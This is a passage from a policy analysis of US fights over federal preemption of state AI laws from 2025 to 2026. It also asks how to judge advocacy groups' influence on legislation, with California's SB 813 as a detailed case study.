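That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded in an analysis that the exemptions might not work. Critics pointed out that the moratorium would still cover a state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If a state required chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children, a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that retraining was a disproportionate burden. The exemption might then fail to protect the law it was written for.

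On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, spent the day attacking the compromise on Bannon's show. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she was withdrawing from the deal. An hour later she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely.

The amendment needed 51 votes. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined the 47 Democrats, and Susan Collins of Maine provided the 51st vote. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but the president made no public statement that night. After 4 a.m. on Tuesday, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

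The margin makes the result look more decisive than it was. On Monday morning the Republicans seemed to have enough votes for the five-year version. Once they had lost, a senator had little to gain by voting for the provision and might have to explain that vote to constituents.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption started again almost immediately. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute said that week, "we're just getting started." In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by then, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add it to the annual defence bill.

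ARI responded with a second letter from state lawmakers. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* lists the signers as 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states, which adds up to 280 rather than 290. Republicans made up half the signers in June but only 37% in November. Trump's public demand may have discouraged some of them, though ARI also had less time to collect signatures, since it published the letter within about a week of the news about Scalise.

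The opposition still included prominent Republicans. UnHerd (2025) listed Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as opponents, along with Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. The final defence act contained no preemption clause.

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, a condition similar to the one that had caused Cruz so much trouble. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the order and the disputes that followed.

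Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an older privacy group, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a judge has to agree that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order still gives states a reason to hesitate, because defending a law in court is expensive and they could lose broadband money.

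Colorado may be an example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law that relies mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had worried about the original law since the day he signed it.

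### The coalition for a temporary override

On 28 January 2026, representatives of 43 organisations asked Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited period. Three new groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026): the Abundance Institute, the Alliance for the Future and Build American AI. Thierer signed for R Street. Other signers came from established free-market organisations such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, trade associations such as NetChoice, and state think tanks from Arizona to New Hampshire.

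In response to the defeat, the signers asked for "temporary" and "targeted" preemption and stressed that existing laws would still apply. They also wrote more about consumers, arguing that companies would raise prices to cover the cost of complying with many sets of rules.

But they did not say how long the override should last, which state laws it should cover or what federal rules should follow, so the coalition's proposal did not meet an objection Carson had raised earlier. After the 2025 vote, Carson said that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter", according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

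The signers also made two complaints that are hard to combine, warning that the market would be fragmented and that a few states could end up setting a standard for the whole country. If companies everywhere follow California's rules, they face less of a patchwork, and the stronger complaint is about democracy, because people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators. Both problems could still exist at once, on different subjects.

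The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a member of the coalition, welcomed it in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, except for its proposal for grants to small businesses. Thierer criticised a rival draft that Blackburn had released the same week.

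### The three-year clause

Republicans could not expect to pass a stand-alone bill without Democratic votes in the Senate. Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote that even if the president, Congress and the courts were all involved in the same effort, they would need a bipartisan compromise. Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found Lori Trahan. She said the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 had persuaded her to act.

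Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. In return, the largest developers would have had federal safety duties. State attorneys general could have helped enforce those duties, but the federal government could have taken over a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

Accounts differed on how much state law the clause would have removed. Trahan's office said it would remove a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks. The office also said Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner counted the Illinois measure among those the draft would leave alone. Some commentators thought the clause would affect only those three frontier laws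 and future ones like them.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought a court would read it much more broadly. In Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the argument has three steps:

1. The draft defined "development" as almost everything a developer does to a model before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough.
2. "Specifically regulating" is a new phrase in preemption law. With similar wording, courts have looked at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.
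3. A state law aimed at companies that run chatbots could therefore fall if the only realistic way to comply is to retrain the model.

On this reading, the clause would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's new, milder law. It might also have overridden Idaho's law on chatbot safety. Bullock worried even more about laws states had not yet written, because a three-year ban would have covered 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be much greater.

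A few days before the draft came out, ARI started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Carson told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum the states set into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's parts on catastrophic risk but did not think they justified preemption.

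Older organisations also objected, and many people on each side thought the sponsors' compromise gave up too much. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal", and the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no". On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, which had signed the January letter, complained about the audits required of developers.

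### From a ceiling to a floor

Bullock proposed "one-to-one preemption," under which Congress would override a state rule only if it replaced it with a federal rule on the same subject. The sponsors' July bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes close to this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would set federal rules on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and enforce general laws.

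The change divided the opponents of the June draft. Bullock, who had thought the draft would do more harm than good, warmly praised the new bill. Public Knowledge, an established consumer group, endorsed it, according to a Trahan press release collected by Capitol Releases. ARI and its allies still wanted states to be free to go further. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had foreseen such a split after the 2025 vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said, as quoted in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

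Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission looked for a way to preempt state laws without Congress. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The November election changed what the sponsors could pass. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set minimum protections. States could keep laws that protect people more, but federal law would override weaker ones.

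This would meet Carson's objection to a national maximum, but it would give up most of what the January coalition wanted, because a company could still face fifty different rules as long as each was strict enough. And if a state required fewer reports than Congress but imposed much larger fines, a court might have to decide which law was more protective.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act had not passed the House. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

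### Why did the 2025 moratorium fail?

Participants give different explanations for why the provision failed, and most credit themselves. The timing gives advocacy groups a good claim. LawAI circulated a legal memo about the provision's exemptions on Sunday night, other groups passed it on, and Blackburn left the deal within a day, citing "problems with the language". Transformer credits Encode and ARI as well as LawAI. But the groups had campaigned for weeks, and on Monday morning the provision still seemed likely to pass. The memo could change the outcome only because Blackburn, whose vote mattered, cared about the exempted laws.

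Opposition from the governors and attorneys general explains how Republicans could resist something Trump's allies wanted. A senator who sided with Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, could say he was defending his state rather than defying Trump. The officials' opposition also lasted, which may help explain why the attempt to use the defence bill failed in November. It explains the events of 30 June less well, because most of these officials had stated their views before Cruz and Blackburn reached their compromise.

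Child safety and the music industry best explain what Blackburn wanted. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) lists Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign to protect children online as her main motives. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Cruz evidently thought these were the objections he had to meet, since he wrote exemptions for them.

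Yet concern for children also gave Blackburn a reason to keep the deal, which she had accepted partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act. AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that her withdrawal stopped whatever momentum that bill had left. She must have thought the threat to state laws was serious enough to risk the bill, or felt pressure from somewhere else.

Bannon and Davis say the pressure came from them. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Republican aides and lobbyists also gave the two men full credit. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, although his own organisation had opposed the moratorium and could have claimed some credit. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Bannon and Davis's campaign could explain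 why other Republicans gave up so quickly, and Trump's silence made that easier, but weeks of opposition had already made the provision vulnerable.

The vote count fits the view that individual senators decided the result. Without Blackburn's support, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have had only 50 votes, one short of passing, even with Hawley, Paul and Collins in favor. It might have gained another vote, since two other Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had also expressed concerns. This explanation doesn't cover why Blackburn changed her mind.

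The explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. State officials made it politically safe for Republicans to object, and Blackburn's commitments to children and musicians determined what she would accept. LawAI gave her a specific reason to think the compromise didn't meet those commitments, and Bannon's audience offered her political support for abandoning it. There is too little evidence to say which of these influences were necessary to her decision.

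Transformer doubted that the vote was a victory for AI safety as such, and guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would have passed. The reaction to the FRONTIER Act partly supports this guess, since several groups that fear such risks accepted a narrow override of those laws. But the Act also offered federal rules in exchange, which the 2025 moratorium did not.

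## Is there proof that the groups changed any law?

The best-documented case is California's SB 813, which the new group Fathom sponsored and the state enacted in September 2026. Legislative records show where the idea came from and how much of it legislators removed. No federal AI law is documented this well, partly because Congress has passed so few. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, also does not apply to Congress.

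A match between a group's proposals and a later law is weak evidence that the group influenced it. Lawmakers may seek out advisers who already agree with them, as Senator Jim Banks may have done when he took on a Horizon fellow. They might have passed the same law without the advice.

Groups also publicise their successes more than their failures. If Congress would have adopted four of a group's 40 recommendations anyway, the group can list four laws that follow its advice without having influenced any of them. A group's real influence can also be missed. If it talks a committee chair out of a bad clause, the law contains no trace of the group's work, and outsiders may never learn about it.

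### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A proposal that appeared after legislators had settled the wording cannot have shaped it. Dates can also make influence unlikely, as with ARI's letter about Nvidia's H20 chip, which came only days before the Commerce Department restricted the chip. But even a proposal that came well before a decision doesn't prove influence, because other people may have proposed the same thing earlier or in private.

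Matching text is good evidence of where a bill's language came from when the wording is unusual. Anyone might write "independent audit", but if a bill uses a term that one group invented, or repeats a mistake from its draft, the bill's author almost certainly got the words from that group or from someone who had read its work. Even so, the match doesn't show that the group changed the result, since a legislator who had already decided to act may have borrowed the words to save time.

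Participants can explain why somebody changed their mind, which documents rarely do. But they have reasons to exaggerate their own role, since groups want donors to think they are effective and legislators like to take credit for their own laws. After the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, most participants credited themselves. Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest or comes from someone with little stake in the answer, such as committee staff.

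The hardest test is to give a plausible account of what would have happened without the group. Nobody can observe this, so the best substitute is a comparison with similar bills the group did not work on, or with states where it was not active. If legislators elsewhere passed much the same law without its help, the group probably made less difference than it thinks. The comparison is never exact, because states differ and ideas spread between them.

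### What researchers have measured

Much of the research on influence concerns federal agencies, because they have to publish much of what outsiders send them. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to invite and consider written comments.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied comments on 40 AI dockets, which are public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after exclusions that included copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter with a statistical model that adjusts for comment length.

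A typical business comment of average length cited about four sources. A civil society comment of the same length cited about nine.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

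Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did, and civil society groups cited more of every kind of source.

Tran and colleagues found little support in the comments alone for some scholars' worry that companies "capture" regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that only the companies can produce. They also concluded that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who give regulators a wider range of options.

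That conclusion goes further than the data. A group can cite thirty papers that all support one side, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source. They themselves cite a 2025 study by Furnas and colleagues that found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of the party divide. A long list of references can therefore still reflect partisan selection.

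The researchers also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but just 38 of them made 55% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues do not name them, so it is unclear whether any of the new AI groups are among them.

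Universities produced 40% of the research articles that businesses cited, and businesses produced 16%, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which are papers that have not yet gone through peer review. These made up 64% of the business-produced articles they cited.

These results describe the evidence that groups supply but do not measure influence, so a well-sourced comment may have changed nothing. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. The researchers also chose only dockets where the agency had responded in some way, for example with a report.

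Even a citation by the agency is weak evidence that a comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

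A citation therefore shows only that officials acknowledged a group's comment. Even in the third of cases where the text did change, the agency may have had a different reason. Also, Love's study covers federal rules in general, and agencies may behave differently on AI, where they have less experience.

Earlier research disagrees about how much comments matter. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what they got. Both findings could be right if a few important comments have a large effect that disappears when averaged over thousands. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments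 with data and technical recommendations. That supports the new groups' strategy of supplying expertise, though officials might say so even if politics usually decided the outcome.

Influence on Congress is harder to study this way, because members don't have to publish or answer the advice they receive. Tran and colleagues believe that industry has an "enormous advantage" through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony, and cite 2026 studies by Birhane and colleagues on the media and by Leach on testimony. If they are right, a study of comments leaves out the channels where industry is strongest. It also leaves out most of the work of groups such as ARI and the AI Policy Network, which concentrate on legislators.

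### How Fathom's proposal became SB 813

Fathom, a charity that also supports the FRONTIER Act's system of private verifiers, gets its money from philanthropists and refuses donations from corporations, including AI laboratories, according to its *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*.

Fathom's proposal grew out of an academic idea called regulatory markets, in which the government sets goals for an industry and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way of meeting them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes such markets as one example of the legal infrastructure that AI needs, alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, is also a senior adviser to Fathom.

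In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman describes how the group adapted the idea. In one of the polls Fathom commissioned, 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, while 45% said they would trust the federal government. Fathom then consulted hundreds of people. Its advisers recommended starting with tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, because every state has it, so one state's decision about the care developers owe the public could influence other states.

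The result was the "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO), a private body that a state would license to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get more legal protection in negligence lawsuits.

In January 2025, Fathom (2025) announced that it had brought in Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center to work on private governance. By 26 March, State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, had a bill to create MROs in California. The bill changed a great deal over the next 18 months. The table compares three versions, using the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

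| | March 2025 | July 2026, with committee amendments | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the verifiers | Multistakeholder regulatory organizations | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Who approves them | Attorney General | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who chooses the safety standards | Each verifier, in its own plan | The commission | Verifiers propose their own methods; the agency considers existing standards |
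| Effect in a lawsuit | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

The bill's timing and wording suggest that Fathom was a source for it. The group had been working on private governance before the bill appeared, and two writers are very unlikely to have coined the phrase "multistakeholder regulatory organization" independently.

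The official record leaves little doubt that Fathom proposed California's SB 813. In that state, the "sponsor" or "source" of a bill is the outside organisation that proposes it to a legislator, and committee staff name it in their analyses. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source. Committee staff had no obvious reason to flatter the group, and in 2025 they criticised its proposal at length. Congress produces no equivalent record, which is one reason claims of influence are easier to check in Sacramento than in Washington.

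The participants' accounts of the bill's origins vary with the audience. *A Market for AI Regulation?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast that Fathom promotes on its website, presents the bill as a proposal by Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman. But in the essay on Fathom's research, Freedman wrote that "We aren't alone" in favouring MROs and that Senator McNerney had introduced a bill "which Fathom supports". A reader could easily conclude from this wording that the bill was the senator's own idea.

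The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* credits the governor's expert panel, saying the law carries out one of its main recommendations. It does not mention Fathom. The panel did call for testing of AI models, according to LAist's *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models*. But Governor Gavin Newsom released the panel's final report on 17 June 2025, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). SB 813 had already had its first committee hearing by then, so the report can't be the source of the original bill. It may well have helped the bill survive, since a legislator would rather defend the governor's experts than a group that few voters have heard of.

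### What legislators took out

The legal protection was the main reason for a developer to seek certification, and it did not last. Under the original bill, a certified developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage even if it had been careless, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally. Companies that used its product would have had the same defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a firm that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held either the firm or the developer liable.

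Eight days before the hearing on 29 April 2025, Fathom published a letter of support from scholars including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers (announced in *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025)). Several older organisations opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue on behalf of injured people, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. Three other advocacy groups urged McNerney to remove the legal shield entirely.

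McNerney agreed to weaken it so that a court would presume a certified developer had taken due care unless the other side produced evidence that the developer had not. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) confirms that the bill contained this presumption by May. In the law Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

By the same tests, the opponents influenced this part of the law at least as much as Fathom did. They objected before the first change, committee staff tied that change to objections like theirs, and the final wording is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do without a new law.

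Encode, another new group, won a smaller change that is just as well documented. The 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission, with the governor choosing most of the members. Encode asked for the legislature to appoint some of them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, McNerney responded by giving one appointment to the Assembly's speaker and one to the Senate Rules Committee. But legislators then dropped the whole commission, so the law does not include Encode's change.

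It is harder to say who got the commission removed. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance and every other field that uses AI. The final law leaves the commission out, which is consistent with that complaint, but legislators could also have wanted to save money or avoid creating another public body.

### Would California have passed the law without Fathom?

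California legislators wanted independent AI audits regardless of what Fathom did. They had put audit requirements into at least seven other bills in two years, though none had become law with the requirement intact by July 2026. Anthropic had also argued for outside testing in March 2024, a year before SB 813 took shape.

The closest comparison is AB 1405, a separate bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to create a public register of AI auditors. It was already before the Assembly in April 2025. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), it became law in September 2026 and gives auditors until 2029 to register. Without Fathom, California might well have had only this register.

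SB 813's additions to the register are therefore a fair estimate of Fathom's effect. Auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks can get a special status from the state. The Government Operations Agency must consult working groups and publish its criteria by the start of 2028. Approved verifiers must report on their methods every year. These are real changes, but they place no duty on the companies that build AI. The law states that nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or sell an AI system.

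Even this estimate may overstate Fathom's influence, because Hadfield or another supporter of regulatory markets could have found a different sponsor. It may also understate it, because McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that they were working together on their bills, which may have helped AB 1405 pass. The law could also matter more later, since Newsom has issued an executive order to speed it up and bring in experts to consider a larger role for verification.

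In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires outside audits without adopting Fathom's design. The largest frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law sets requirements for auditors but creates no special class of approved verifiers. Illinois went further than California in requiring companies to let outsiders check their work.

Fathom's particular model has also spread. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot programme with up to five verifiers and a bill in Ohio. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, use the same name for the verifiers, which suggests a common source. This is the best evidence that Fathom has affected the debate in Washington, but Congress has not passed the bill.

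Fathom also had its own interest in the law. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations would probably qualify as verifiers, and that it was one of them. The committee's staff described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". The final law lets verifiers charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Fathom refuses corporate donations, but that would not necessarily stop it from earning these fees. Its interest makes its enthusiasm for the model less persuasive, but doesn't weaken the evidence that it influenced the law.

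### A "landmark" law that orders a study

Fathom says on its website that it works to "secure legislative and policy wins". On 13 April 2026, it celebrated one in Virginia, where Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed AI legislation that Fathom (2026) called "landmark". It announced that Virginia had become the first state to advance the framework of independent verification organizations through legislation.

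As Kalkar and colleagues explain, the law requires a state commission on technology to assess whether such verifiers would be feasible and useful in Virginia. It creates no verifiers and places no new requirements on AI companies.

Fathom probably had some influence. It had been promoting private verifiers for more than a year, and the law uses Fathom's term for them. This is evidence that the idea reached Virginia's legislators, but much weaker evidence that it persuaded them. The bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, but a study is easy to support because members can vote to learn more about an idea whether they like it or doubt it.

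If Virginia had passed nothing, AI developers there would have the same duties to have their models checked as they have now, which weakens the claim. "Landmark" fits a law that changes what companies must do, as the Illinois law does, much better than it fits a request for a report.

The announcement accurately described what the law does, and anyone who read past the headline would have learned that it orders an evaluation. The risk is that donors and journalists simply count laws. They would then count Virginia's study and California's system of approved verifiers as one win each, and leave out the legal shield that Fathom lost in California.

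A more useful impact report would list the bills that failed and the clauses that legislators removed. It would also include the group's dated drafts, so that outsiders could compare them with the final text. Groups have little reason to do this while their rivals report only successes, but donors could make it a condition of a grant.
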